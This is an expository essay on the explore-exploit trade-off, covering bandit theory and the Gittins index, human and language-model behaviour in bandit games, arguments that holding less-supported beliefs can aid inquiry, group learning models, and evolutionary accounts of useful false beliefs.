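Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce Rothschild's problem to two customers. Suppose each customer will pay up to either $100 or $52. The seller doesn't know how common the richer kind is, and considers every proportion equally likely. If she charges $52 twice, she makes $104. If she charges the first customer $100, she has an even chance of a sale. After a sale, her credence that the second customer will pay $100 rises to 2/3, so she charges $100 again. After a refusal it falls to 1/3, and she charges $52. Her expected total is

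$50 + ½ × $66.67 + ½ × $52 = $109.33.

She gives up $2 on average with the first customer in order to learn, and gains more than $7 with the second. She doesn't have to believe that the first customer will buy, because a credence of 0.5 is enough.

This works if the customers don't mind what she learns. In Loginova and Taylor's main result, a single repeat buyer may refuse a high price he could afford so that the seller won't charge it again. The seller then often does best to charge prices that reveal nothing about him.

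According to *bandit theory part i* (2016), a planner can in principle find the best strategy by working through every state it might reach, but the number of states can be huge. It grows quickly with more options and more rounds. With ten options that either succeed or fail, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records of successes and failures after 100 rounds. In the 1970s John Gittins found a much shorter method for one important class of these problems. The planner calculates a number for each option, now called the Gittins index, without considering the other options, and always chooses the option with the highest index.

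*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea with a puzzle called Pandora's box. An agent can open boxes at a cost of 1 each and may keep one prize. It has already found a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose Box 1, for an expected net payoff of 11 rather than 10.6. But it can open both, and opening Box 2 first, then Box 1 only if Box 2 is empty, gives an expected 11.4, while the opposite order gives 11.3.

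The Gittins index of a box is the value of a prize in hand at which the box is only just worth opening. For Box 1 this is 12, because a one-half chance of gaining 2 more is worth the fee of 1. For Box 2 it is 13, because a one-fifth chance of gaining 5 more is also worth 1. The agent opens Box 2 first because its index is higher, even though the agent is 80% confident that Box 2 is empty.

The same reasoning applies to options A and B. Suppose a planner knows that B succeeds with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, considers the two equally likely, and gives each round's points 1% less weight than the previous round's. Each success multiplies its odds that B is the better option by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The best plan is to keep choosing B until it has failed six more times than it has succeeded, which is what the agent with five imaginary successes does.

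When B has failed five more times than it has succeeded, this planner assigns a probability of only about 12% to B being better. Its expected reward from choosing B is 0.42 points, compared with a known 0.5 from A. It still chooses B, because if B is better it can collect the difference for many rounds, and if B is worse it can soon stop. The imaginary successes therefore have the same effect as valuing information, and the planner gets the same results without them.

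The best amount of optimism depends on how much the future matters. A planner that gives each round 10% less weight than the last stops when failures outnumber successes by two, like an agent with one imaginary success. With a discount of 0.1%, it stops when they do so by eleven, like an agent with ten imaginary successes. A designer who adds imaginary successes without doing the calculation has to guess how many to add.

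Even the planner with a 1% discount gives up on B 9% of the time when B is better, which illustrates Rothschild's result. It then has a credence of about 8% that B is better and no reason to collect more evidence, though it doesn't outright believe anything false.

Scully and Terenin stress that the Gittins index is optimal only for a limited range of problems. Its standard form requires that an option change only when the agent tries it, and that trying one option reveal nothing about the others. Outside that range, an index often works well but may not be optimal, and finding the best plan may take too much computation. Optimism is then a substitute that takes little computation. Any false belief it involves helps by saving computation, and the agent can avoid the false belief by putting the optimism in its rule for choosing instead of in its estimates.

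### Low regret leaves some estimates poor

Researchers usually judge a bandit method by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option in every round. Suppose one machine gives one point with probability 0.6 and another gives one point with probability 0.4. An agent that chooses the worse machine 50 times in 1,000 rounds has an expected regret of 50 × 0.2 = 10 points.

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret must keep growing for any method that works well on every problem of this kind. In a long run of T rounds, the agent must try the worse machine at least about (ln T)/D times, where D measures how easy the two machines are to tell apart. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.081. That is about 85 trials of the worse machine in 1,000 rounds and 170 in a million, though the formula is exact only as T becomes very large. An agent that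 stopped trying it sooner would do badly on other problems, where the machine that looks worse has only been unlucky.

An agent with low regret therefore learns much more about the best option than about the others. After a million rounds, 170 of them on the worse machine, its estimate for that machine is typically off by almost four percentage points, and its estimate for the better machine by about a twentieth of a percentage point. If it divided its trials equally, it could get both estimates right to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it would lose about 100,000 points of reward. The poor estimate is not a false belief if the agent keeps track of the estimate's uncertainty.

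Poor estimates matter more if the agent later has to use them for something else. Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz studied an agent that practises, then recommends one option, and is judged only on that recommendation. They proved that methods with very low regret during practice give less reliable recommendations. Suppose the agent practises 1,000 times with the two machines. If it tries each machine 500 times, the chance that the worse one looks better is less than one in a billion. If it tries the worse one only 85 times, the chance is one in several thousand. An agent that expects to be tested on what it knows should therefore explore more evenly than one that earns points as it learns.

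### What people do in these games

Experiments suggest that people value information, but don't show clearly what people believe about the options. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalysed a study in which 21 people each played 128 short games with three options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points. The experimenters told the players, truthfully, that the options would not change during a game. In each game, the experimenters dictated the first six choices, and the players then made between one and six of their own.

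In half of the games, the dictated choices included four trials of one option, two of another and none of the third. Players often chose the unseen option as soon as they were free to. Guo and Yu modelled this with a rule similar to an upper confidence bound, in which an option's attraction is its estimated payment plus a bonus for uncertainty. They combined the rule with three accounts of how people learn. In the model that fit best, people behave as though payments drift over time, although the players had been told that they don't.

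With this model, the bonus for uncertainty was much larger than with the others, typically 40 to 80 points, or about as much as the estimated payment itself. It accounted for more than half of the players' first free choices. Guo and Yu conclude that earlier studies underestimated how much people explore to reduce uncertainty, because those studies used the wrong model of learning and so counted many such choices as random.

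The result doesn't show that a false belief in drift makes people explore more, and one part of the drift model discourages exploration. The estimate for an option falls while a player leaves it alone, which favours staying with the current choice. With Guo and Yu's average values, an estimate of 50 points drops to about 42 after one round without a trial, and would eventually approach −82 if the option stayed untried. Since no option could give less than 1 point, this is hard to read as a literal belief about rewards. The players may instead have been learning in a habitual way that suits a changing world. Those whose behaviour fitted a more stable world tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.49), so there is no sign that treating the options as changing helped players here.

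When options change over time, an agent that keeps its credences up to date has a reason to look again at one it has rejected. Knox, Otto and colleagues (2012) studied this in *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making*, using a game in which two options repeatedly overtake each other in payoff. They asked whether people change their beliefs only when they see something change, or also as time passes, like a driver who saw a red light ten seconds ago and now thinks it more likely to be green.

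Suppose there is a 10% chance in each round that the lower-paying option overtakes the higher one, and a player keeps choosing the option that was last ahead. If his option falls behind and then overtakes again, he will see its payment jump. If he sees no jump, the chance that the other option is now ahead rises to about 36% after five rounds and 50% after nine. He therefore doesn't need to overestimate the other option to have a reason to check it. He should check it after about nine rounds if he cares only about the next payment, and sooner if he plans ahead, because what he learns will also improve his later choices.

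Knox and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs as time passed, but chose whichever option they thought would pay more in the next round. Their beliefs were closer to the ideal than their planning was. Erica Yu (2012), in *Planning for uncertainty*, pointed out that a short-sighted player who sometimes chose at random did almost as well in Knox and colleagues' simulations as an ideal planner, which makes the two hard to tell apart. People may also have explored at different rates because they had different beliefs about how often the options changed places. Yu suggested asking players how likely they thought a change was.

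### Language models in bandit games

A language model can also play these games by reading a description of the options and the results so far, then writing its next choice. This is called *in-context* learning. The model's internal settings stay the same, so it can learn about the options only from the text it is given.

*TextBandit* (2025) gives models between two and five options and tells them after each choice only whether they earned a token. In the two-option version, one option yields a token with probability 0.65 and the other with probability 0.3, and the model never sees these probabilities. Even this easy game requires some exploration. A player that tried each option once and then stayed with the one that yielded a token, tossing a coin if the results were equal, would settle on the worse option about a third of the time.

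*DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes a way to make language models explore better without further training. In its bandit tests, a control setting changes during the game so that the model explores early and exploits later. The comparison methods include upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling, one that always exploits, and one that exploits except for occasional random choices. Unlike these methods, a language model has to express its choice in words, may produce an answer that names no option, and may give different answers to the same text. Some of its apparent exploration may therefore be chance, as with the human players.

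*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the wording of a task biases how language models divide their choices between exploring and exploiting. Renaming the options doesn't affect a conventional bandit algorithm, which uses only the options' numbers and rewards. A language model also uses expectations about the names and setting that it learned in training. These can help if they fit the task. For example, a model choosing between medicines may reasonably start with different expectations for "antibiotic" and "sugar pill".

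If the names are misleading, the expectations they create can work like imaginary results. A promising-sounding name has the same effect as a few imaginary successes, and its main harm is some extra trials. A bad-sounding name is more dangerous. In the example with A and B, a single imaginary failure at the start would put B's average below 0.5, and the agent would switch to A without trying B.

A model's choices alone don't show whether it firmly believes that the option with the bad name is worse, or gives the name some weight but remains unsure. To help distinguish the two, researchers could ask the model after each round how often it expects each option to give a reward, then compare its answers with its choices. Yu suggested a similar approach for people.

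## Holding a less supported view in order to learn

A bandit algorithm can try an option with a lower estimated reward without first raising that estimate. People may find this harder, because their beliefs affect which questions they ask and which evidence they notice. Someone might therefore learn more by holding a view that her present evidence doesn't support.

### Exploring with beliefs

A diner choosing between a familiar restaurant and a new one faces a trade-off between exploring and exploiting because she can eat at only one tonight, she will learn only about the one she picks, and she will eat out again. If a friend gave her an honest report on the new restaurant, she could learn about it and still eat at her favourite. If she were leaving town tomorrow, she would have no use for the information.

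A person can be in a similar position with her beliefs. She can't be confident of a claim and undecided about it at the same time, her view affects what evidence she collects, and she will rely on it again later. Aronowitz (2021), in *Exploring by Believing*, argues that every feature of action that creates the trade-off applies equally well to belief. A person may then have to choose between a view she expects to be more accurate given her current evidence and one she expects to help her learn more and be more accurate in the long run. Aronowitz concludes that choosing the second is sometimes rational, so what it is rational to believe now can depend on what a person expects to do later.

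The article claims only that exploring in this way is sometimes permissible. Aronowitz's dissertation, *Rational Structures in Learning and Memory* (2018), went further and argued that people should sometimes believe what their evidence doesn't yet warrant, if this puts them in a better position to get evidence later. If exploring is permissible but not required, two people with the same evidence can hold different views, one exploring and the other not, without either being irrational.

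A belief affects learning most simply through action, as when a doctor who is sure of her diagnosis orders no more tests, but it can also affect learning through imagination. In the summary of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, Aronowitz wrote that her result "hangs on the connection between what we believe and how we imagine". Suppose a historian thinks the older of two sisters probably wrote an unsigned letter. She pictures the older sister at her desk in London and pays no attention to the letter's complaint about the noise of the sea. If she believed the younger sister wrote it, she might remember that this sister once spent a summer in Brighton, and look for a hotel register. The register could settle the question, but she is unlikely to think of it while she holds the better-supported view.

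Whether people's beliefs are exploratory in this way is a question for psychology. The same summary mentions preliminary experiments on it.

### What a month of doubt costs

The Brier score lets us compare the accuracy lost by exploring with the accuracy gained. Suppose a biologist is 80% confident that the fish in a pond died from lack of oxygen, and thinks the only other possibility is a chemical spill. A laboratory test would give her the answer by next month. But she orders tests only for questions that seem open to her, and this one won't seem open unless her confidence falls to about 50%.

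If 0.8 is the right credence for her evidence and she keeps it, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 a month, or 0.32 over two months. If she moves to 0.5, she scores 0.25 in the first month whatever killed the fish. She then orders the test, learns the answer, and scores 0 in the second month, so her total is 0.25, which is better because it is lower.

If someone's evidence supports a credence of p but she holds q instead, her expected score is higher by (p − q)² for as long as she holds q. Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore adds 0.09 to the biologist's expected score in the first month. If she would order the test at any credence below 0.75, she could move to 0.74 instead and add less than 0.004. The expected accuracy she gives up by exploring depends on how far her credence must fall before she orders the test.

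It also depends on how accurate the test is. The table compares a perfect test with one that gives the right answer 90% of the time, regardless of what killed the fish.

| What the biologist does | First month | Each later month | Total over two months | Total over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0.8, no test | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Moves to 0.5, perfect test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
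| Moves to 0.5, 90% test | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Keeps 0.8, perfect test | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Keeps 0.8, 90% test | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 0.31 |

With the 90% test, doubting is no longer worthwhile over two months, although it is over three. This is partly because the biologist interprets the result from the wrong starting point. If the test indicates a spill, someone who started at 0.5 will be 90% confident that there was one, while someone who started at 0.8 for lack of oxygen will be only about 69% confident. The biologist could avoid this mistake by going back to 0.8 before she reads the result, but only if she has kept a record of what her evidence supported.

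So far she has only an inaccurate credence. She would lose more by believing outright that a spill killed the fish. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point a month and a false one loses 4. If her credence in the lack of oxygen is 0.8, believing in it earns nothing on average. Believing in the spill loses 3 points on average, because it is false with probability 0.8. If only a believer in the spill would order the perfect test, she comes out ahead only if she then knows the truth for more than three months.

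### Testing without doubting

The biologist does best if she keeps her credence at 0.8 and orders the test, provided it is worth its price. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision, and the same is true when the aim is a low Brier score. At 0.8 she already expects even the 90% test to reduce her monthly score from 0.16 to 0.075.

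Doubting therefore helps her only because she habitually doesn't investigate what she thinks she knows. Someone defending Aronowitz's conclusion can reply that real people have such habits and can't always get rid of them. If a person will look for evidence only while she is in doubt, doubt may be her best means of learning. But the inaccuracy is then due to her own limitation, and an agent without the habit would learn as much without being inaccurate.

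She could also use acceptance and do her research as if there had been a spill, like the traveller who planned as if the bridge were open. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction between belief and acceptance, and scientists seem to do something like this when they work for years on an idea that is unlikely to succeed. In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, Fleisher (2023) discusses inquirers who pursue theories that their current evidence doesn't best support. He argues that the evidence alone can't explain why this is worth the risk, because the theories they pursue are too unlikely to be true.

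Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes the attitude such researchers take. A researcher who endorses a theory is committed to it, defends it and builds on it, but doesn't have to believe it. She can endorse it partly because her work will help research as a whole, though that would be a poor reason to believe it.

Acceptance easily solves the biologist's problem, since anyone can order a test while expecting a negative result. The historian's case is harder. She can suppose for an afternoon that the younger sister wrote the letter, and imagine it in detail, as people do when they read novels. But she first has to think of supposing it, and an afternoon of supposing may turn up less than months of believing. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same mystery, persuading one group of an unlikely solution and asking the other only to assume it, and then comparing how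 much relevant evidence each group found. If the believers found much more, that would be a reason to explore with real beliefs, at least for people.

### Accuracy now and accuracy later

Another objection comes from the Brier score itself. Someone with a credence of 0.8 who considers replacing it with q expects the new credence to score

0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × q² = 0.16 + (0.8 − q)²,

which is lowest when q is 0.8. Measures of accuracy with this feature are called strictly proper. By such a measure, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any alternative, so she never seems to have an accuracy-based reason to move without new evidence.

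In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, Ru Ye calls this an important argument for the widely held rule that people shouldn't change their prior credences without new evidence, but tries to resist it. The mathematics leaves some room for this, because the formula compares credences while everything else stays the same, including the evidence the person will get. In the biologist's case, her credence determines whether she orders the test, so a credence that gives her a higher score for the first month can still give her a lower total over two months.

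But the formula also makes exploring by belief unstable. Before she moves, the biologist expects a credence of 0.5 to worsen her score by 0.09. Once she has moved, 0.5 looks like the most accurate credence, with an expected score of 0.25, and her old credence of 0.8 looks overconfident, with an expected score of 0.34. She can't see that she gave up any accuracy unless she remembers why she moved. If she does remember that her evidence supports 0.8, it is doubtful whether she has changed her credence at all. She may only be acting as if it were 0.5, which is acceptance again.

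A follower of Clifford would object at an earlier step, arguing that only evidence for a claim can justify believing it. A test's usefulness is no more evidence that a spill killed the fish than a bribe would be. Unlike a bribe, Aronowitz's reasons for exploring concern getting things right, but someone can accept that the biologist has a good reason connected with truth and still deny that it is a reason to change her belief. In *What Epistemic Reasons Are For*, Aronowitz and Daniel Singer assume that people should believe what their evidence supports, and argue that there are also epistemic reasons for things other than belief. The biologist may have a reason of this kind to order a test.

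People may also be unable to believe something just because it would be useful. The biologist can't decide to be 50% confident the way she can decide to pick up the telephone. Aronowitz argues in a later paper, *A planning theory of belief* (2023), that believing is something we do rather than a state we are in, which makes it less odd to ask what someone might gain by it. People can also change their beliefs indirectly. The biologist could spend a month with colleagues who are convinced that there was a spill, but this would take longer than a laboratory test, and she might not return to her earlier view at the right moment.

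### Paying for true beliefs with a false one

Some philosophers think it is wrong in principle to give up accuracy on one question to gain it on others. In 2013, Selim Berker discussed the case of an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious foundation. She is a bad liar, so she will get the grant only if she comes to believe in God. With the money, she would make many discoveries. If overall accuracy were all that mattered, it would be rational for her to believe in God, even though she thinks all her evidence is against it. Most people judge that the belief would be irrational.

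Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) describes a case in which an agent gets a better total Brier score by denying what she can plainly see. Emily sees a child playing on the lawn. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2. Her Brier score is the sum of her squared errors, so lower is better. If x is 1, she scores 0 on the child she can see, but each of the others has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is then 0.5, which scores 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If x is 0, she scores 1 on the visible child, but the others are certain to come out, so she can predict them perfectly and her total is 1.

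In *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, Jennifer Carr argues that accuracy is not the only aim of inquiry. In one example, a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem whose plants and animals will change in unpredictable ways. She could watch it and remain uncertain about much of it, or she could burn it to ash, after which nearly all her beliefs about it would be accurate. If accuracy were the only aim, she ought to burn it, but no sensible rule of inquiry requires this. In another version, believing that she will burn the ecosystem would cause her to do it, so a rule requiring her to hold the most accurate beliefs would require her to form that one.

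Carr adapts the example to meet objections. One is that a heap of ash may be hard to describe accurately, so the biologist could instead turn the ecosystem into a diamond and bury it in concrete. Another is that watching the ecosystem might reveal general laws of biology, but there could be many similar ecosystems from which she would learn the same laws. According to Carr, the trouble is that people can come to have true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and only discovery is an achievement of inquiry. The distinction isn't always sharp. Asking a partner whether they want dumplings may reveal what they want, but it may also make them want dumplings, because they take the question as a hint.

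The biologist with the dead fish is discovering a truth. Her doubt has no effect on what killed the fish or on the laboratory's result. Carr's distinction therefore doesn't count against her. It does explain what is odd about Emily, whose predictions are accurate because she makes the children come out.

Berker's grant is closer to the biologist's case, because the scientist's discoveries would be real. But the scientist would have to believe something she thinks her evidence refutes, while the biologist's evidence leaves the cause open. Unlike the scientist, the biologist also loses accuracy on the same question she later gets right, so her error doesn't last. These differences make the biologist's case easier to accept, but she still gives up some accuracy now for more later. Someone who thinks each belief has to fit the evidence available at the time will reject both trades.

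### Slow learners in a simulation

Simulations show how a less accurate way of forming estimates can lead to better choices. *Cautious Exploitation* describes simulated organisations choosing among 100 options, such as ways of developing a product, over 100 periods. Each option has a fixed probability of success, and these probabilities cluster around an average of 0.5. An organisation starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every option and changes only the estimate for the option it has just used.

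The learning rate determines how fast the organisation learns. At a rate of 0.1, each result moves its estimate for an option a tenth of the way towards 1 after a success or towards 0 after a failure. An estimate of 0.8 falls to 0.72 after one failure and needs five failures in a row to fall below 0.5, at which point an untried option looks better. At a rate of 0.5, a single failure lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. Another setting determines how often the organisation deliberately chooses options it rates lower.

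The simulations covered 10,000 different sets of options. The organisations that did best learned slowly and always chose the option with the highest estimate, and they earned about 21% less than they would have by choosing the best option every time. Organisations that learned very fast fell about 32% short, however much they explored. Those that learned slowly and explored the most did worst, falling about 44% short.

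The cautious slow learners did well because they almost never gave up a good option once they had it. These organisations typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 options, and the best one they found was better than about 90% of the rest. The slow learners that explored the most tried about 60 options and found better ones. But if the cautious organisations were using one of the top ten options in the second-to-last period, they used it again in the last period nearly every time, while the explorers did so only about 5% of the time.

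This last figure reflects the method of exploring as much as exploration in general. At the highest setting in the simulations, an organisation that rated one option at 0.7 and the other 99 at 0.5 would choose its favourite only about 7% of the time, because there are so many other options. However, the best amount of deliberate exploration was also none under another method, in which the organisation usually chose its favourite and sometimes picked an option at random.

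The comparison most relevant to false beliefs used ten options. Some organisations estimated each option's value by taking the plain average of their results with it, which is the most accurate method when the options don't change. They did best with a moderate amount of exploration, and lost about 12%. Organisations with a learning rate of 0.1 and no deliberate exploration lost about 11%. As results accumulate, each new one changes the average less. After 50 results with a success rate of 80%, it takes about 30 failures in a row to bring the average down to 50%, so an organisation that relies on averages needs some other reason to try other options.

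The slow learner's estimates are less accurate in the long run. If an option succeeds 80% of the time, the slow learner's estimate will keep fluctuating, typically by about nine percentage points above or below that figure, however long it uses the option. An average of 100 results is typically off by four percentage points. The slow-learning organisation still earned slightly more, despite its worse estimates.

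The advantage is small, though, and the organisations with accurate estimates had only one way of exploring. The simulations didn't compare the slow learner with an upper confidence bound or an ideal planner. An organisation could also match the slow learner's choices without giving up the more accurate estimates, by keeping both sets of estimates and using the slow learner's only for choosing, like the agent that used its imaginary successes that way.

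Slow learning also loses its advantage when results are unambiguous. When each option gave a fixed payoff, so that one trial revealed its value, organisations did best with fast learning and moderate exploration. When payoffs changed over time, the best learning rate rose, but using the higher rate made little difference. In the most changeable setting, the loss was about 30% at a rate of 0.3 and about 31% at a rate of 0.1.

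### Groups that keep an unpromising theory alive

Some of these disadvantages look different in a group, where one person's inaccuracy can benefit others. Carr notes that philosophers usually judge a person's rationality by her own beliefs, not by whether she helps others to have accurate ones. The standards for good inquiry might also count that help. A scientist who pursues an unlikely hypothesis may reduce her own chance of being right and still help the scientific community.

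Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) argues that a scientific community can do better when some of its members use a less promising method. His example is a race to find the structure of an important molecule, in which scientists can use either of two methods. Suppose there are ten teams. If all ten use the more promising method, it has a 70% chance of success. If eight use it, the chance drops only to 65%, because extra teams add little, and the other two teams have a 30% chance with the second method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.35 × 0.7, or about 76%. That is higher than the 70% chance when all ten teams use the same method, but a scientist who simply wants to use the method more likely to succeed will choose the first.

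Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives can solve the problem. Suppose the first team to succeed gets all the credit, and each method is equally likely to succeed first if both work. Each of the eight teams using the more promising method then has about a 7% chance of the credit, and each of the two using the other method has about 10%. An ambitious team therefore has a reason to choose the less promising method without misjudging its chances. Endorsement in Fleisher's sense gives a more public-spirited scientist a reason to do the same.

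In simulations published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists lack such reasons. Each simulated scientist uses whichever of two treatments she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem on her own results and those of the scientists she is connected to. In the main simulations, each scientist treats 1,000 patients per round, and the better treatment succeeds only 0.1 percentage points more often than the other. The success rate among 1,000 patients typically differs from the true rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, so bad luck can easily hide the difference between the treatments.

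If the better treatment happens to give poor results early on and everyone sees them, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed fastest, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only her two neighbours' results. In a ring, news of poor results spreads slowly, so some scientists are still using the better treatment when its results improve.

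Zollman found that stubbornness can also keep a group from settling on one treatment too soon. Scientists who began with strong opinions took longer to give up a treatment, and groups of them did well even when everyone saw all the results. But groups with both strong opinions and sparse communication did badly, because they went on disagreeing for too long. His historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was largely right. A few stubborn believers in the 1950s might have established this decades earlier, but one example doesn't show how often people who hold on to a rejected theory turn out to be right.

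The benefit of sparse communication depends on how hard the problem is. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found a benefit only when the treatments are very similar, there are few scientists and each collects little data. Otherwise, groups that share everything are about as reliable and reach the answer sooner.

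To see why, suppose ten clinics each give a new treatment to 20 patients, and the old treatment is known to work half the time.

| True success rate of the new treatment | Chance that it works on fewer than half of one clinic's 20 patients | Chance that it works on fewer than half of all 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | about 0.2% |
| 51% | 38% | 36% |

When the new treatment is clearly better, pooling the results almost rules out a mistake, so the clinics have good reason to share them. When it is only slightly better, pooling hardly helps, and there is a 36% chance that all ten clinics will drop it. If each clinic looked only at its own results, that chance would be about 1 in 17,000, and the clinics that kept using the new treatment could later convince the others. However, patients lose little if everyone settles on the old treatment in this case, because the new one helps only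 one more patient in a hundred.

Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor added confirmation bias to models of this kind in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). The simulated scientists sometimes ignore results that seem unlikely given their beliefs. A moderate bias often made the group more likely to reach the truth, because scientists who favored the better treatment kept using it through a run of bad results. A stronger bias did harm, because some scientists kept ignoring the evidence that would have corrected them.

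Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used a different model in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* and found that reluctance to change one's mind can also damage a group. Two debaters each have an opinion on several questions. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out accepting p while rejecting q, and a debater who holds that combination changes as few opinions as possible. Each debater wants true beliefs but dislikes changing her mind. If she gains 2 points for each true belief and loses 1 for each change of mind, she would rather end with two true beliefs and no changes (4 points) than with three true beliefs after four changes (2 points).

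In this model, pairs of debaters usually ended with the most accurate beliefs when at least one of them used arguments that forced somebody to reconsider, and did much worse when both protected existing opinions. Each debater also had a reason to let the other do the work of changing her mind, and making debaters care more about truth sometimes led to less accurate beliefs. But when debaters sometimes accepted invalid arguments, less argumentative pairs did better in long debates. An invalid argument can rule out the truth, and further arguments may then lead the debaters away from it.

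Handfield and colleagues compare a debater's reluctance to the choice between exploring and exploiting, but say the parallel isn't exact, because nobody in their model runs an experiment. This probably explains why stubbornness helps Zollman's scientists and hurts the debaters. A scientist who sticks with an unpopular treatment produces new data about it that others can use, whereas a stubborn debater produces no new evidence and may avoid the arguments that would have helped both sides.

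The scientists in the network models need to be stubborn or badly informed only because each of them always uses the treatment she thinks is better. If a research council paid two of the clinics to keep testing the less promising treatment, the group would keep getting results on it, and everyone could share all the data and have accurate credences. Patients might object to getting a treatment their own doctor thinks is worse, which is one reason why trials assign treatments at random while experts are still unsure. A laboratory scientist working on an unlikely theory doesn't face this objection. If she endorses the theory while privately giving it a credence of 0.2, she can notice when that credence has fallen to 0.02 and move on to something else.

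## Beliefs that are useful although false

A stubborn scientist's false belief may help her colleagues find the truth. Other false beliefs might keep the believer herself safe, make her try harder or help her impress people, even if nobody learns anything from them.

### When false alarms are cheap

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 100. If the probability of danger is p, ignoring it causes 100 × p units of harm on average, and reacting causes 1 − p. An agent should therefore react whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. When p is just above that, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false, but the agent still does better than one that waits for stronger evidence.

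In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that natural selection has built this kind of bias into human thinking, an approach called error management theory. In one example, a walker sees something long and thin in a place with nine sticks for every snake. Stepping away from a stick does 1 unit of harm, and failing to step away from a snake does 50. The walker should step away even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that, which, combined with the nine-to-one ratio, makes the chance of a snake only about 2%.

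Haselton and Nettle use the same reasoning to explain many other biases. People judge approaching sounds to be closer than receding ones at the same distance, so they get ready too early rather than too late. Men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit. They argue that each sex makes the mistake that did less harm to its chances of having surviving children. Where failure does little harm and success is valuable, the theory predicts too much optimism.

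### Acting cautiously without a false belief

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the walker has a false belief whenever she steps away from a stick, even if she thinks it is probably a stick.

McKay and Dennett illustrate this reply with the example of crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are almost sure no car is coming. They believe only that there might be one, which is true even if the road is empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they might well bet that none was, because a mistake in either direction would then be equally bad. Researchers could test the walker in the same way. If she jumps back but would bet at even odds that the object is a stick, she hasn't mistaken it for a snake.

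An accurate credence with a cautious decision rule also works better than an exaggerated credence when an agent has several decisions to make. Suppose a mushroom has a 2% chance of being poisonous, eating a safe one is worth 1, and being poisoned is a loss of 100. A forager should leave it alone, and she would do so even if she wrongly thought the chance was 50%. But if a friend had already eaten one, that false belief would lead her to pay 20 for an antidote that is worth only 2 on average.

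McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory also needs the assumption that something limits people's ability to form accurate Bayesian beliefs. Otherwise, people could hold accurate beliefs and still act cautiously. Johnson and colleagues (2013) likewise describe the biases as the best way to manage errors "under cognitive and evolutionary constraints". A mind that exaggerates a danger may have evolved more easily than one that weighs the probability of each error against its harm. In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, a response to critics, McKay and Dennett say that whether this is so will remain unclear until somebody works out what resources each kind of mind needs.

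### The candidates that McKay and Dennett reject

In their original article, McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that natural selection favoured for their own sake. They exclude malfunctions and lucky accidents, and require that each candidate be a real belief and that the benefit come from the belief itself. This last condition excludes false alarms, even when people believe them. An oversensitive smoke detector is better than one that misses fires, but a detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still.

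Some apparent examples of useful false beliefs aren't beliefs. A visitor may tremble on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon while knowing that it is safe. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this automatic, belief-like reaction an "alief". Believing a liar is also a poor example, because it usually benefits the liar rather than the believer.

It is harder to show that delusions are useful. McKay and Dennett discuss a musician who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident and came to believe that his former partner, who had left him, was still faithful. His doctor thought the delusion protected him from despair. McKay and Dennett suggest that minds might have something like a fuse, which breaks under extreme stress and allows comforting beliefs to form. But the musician also had severe head injuries, which may have caused the delusion, and comfort doesn't necessarily lead to more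 surviving children.

Religion might help believers if fear of punishment by gods stops them from acting selfishly when others would find out. In one experiment, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" and "prophet" gave more money to a stranger. But words such as "civic" and "contract" had a similar effect. When Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment with religious words in 2015, they found no effect. In another study, students cheated less after hearing that someone had seen a ghost in the testing room, but the researchers didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett add that evolution could have made people careful about getting caught without making them believe in gods.

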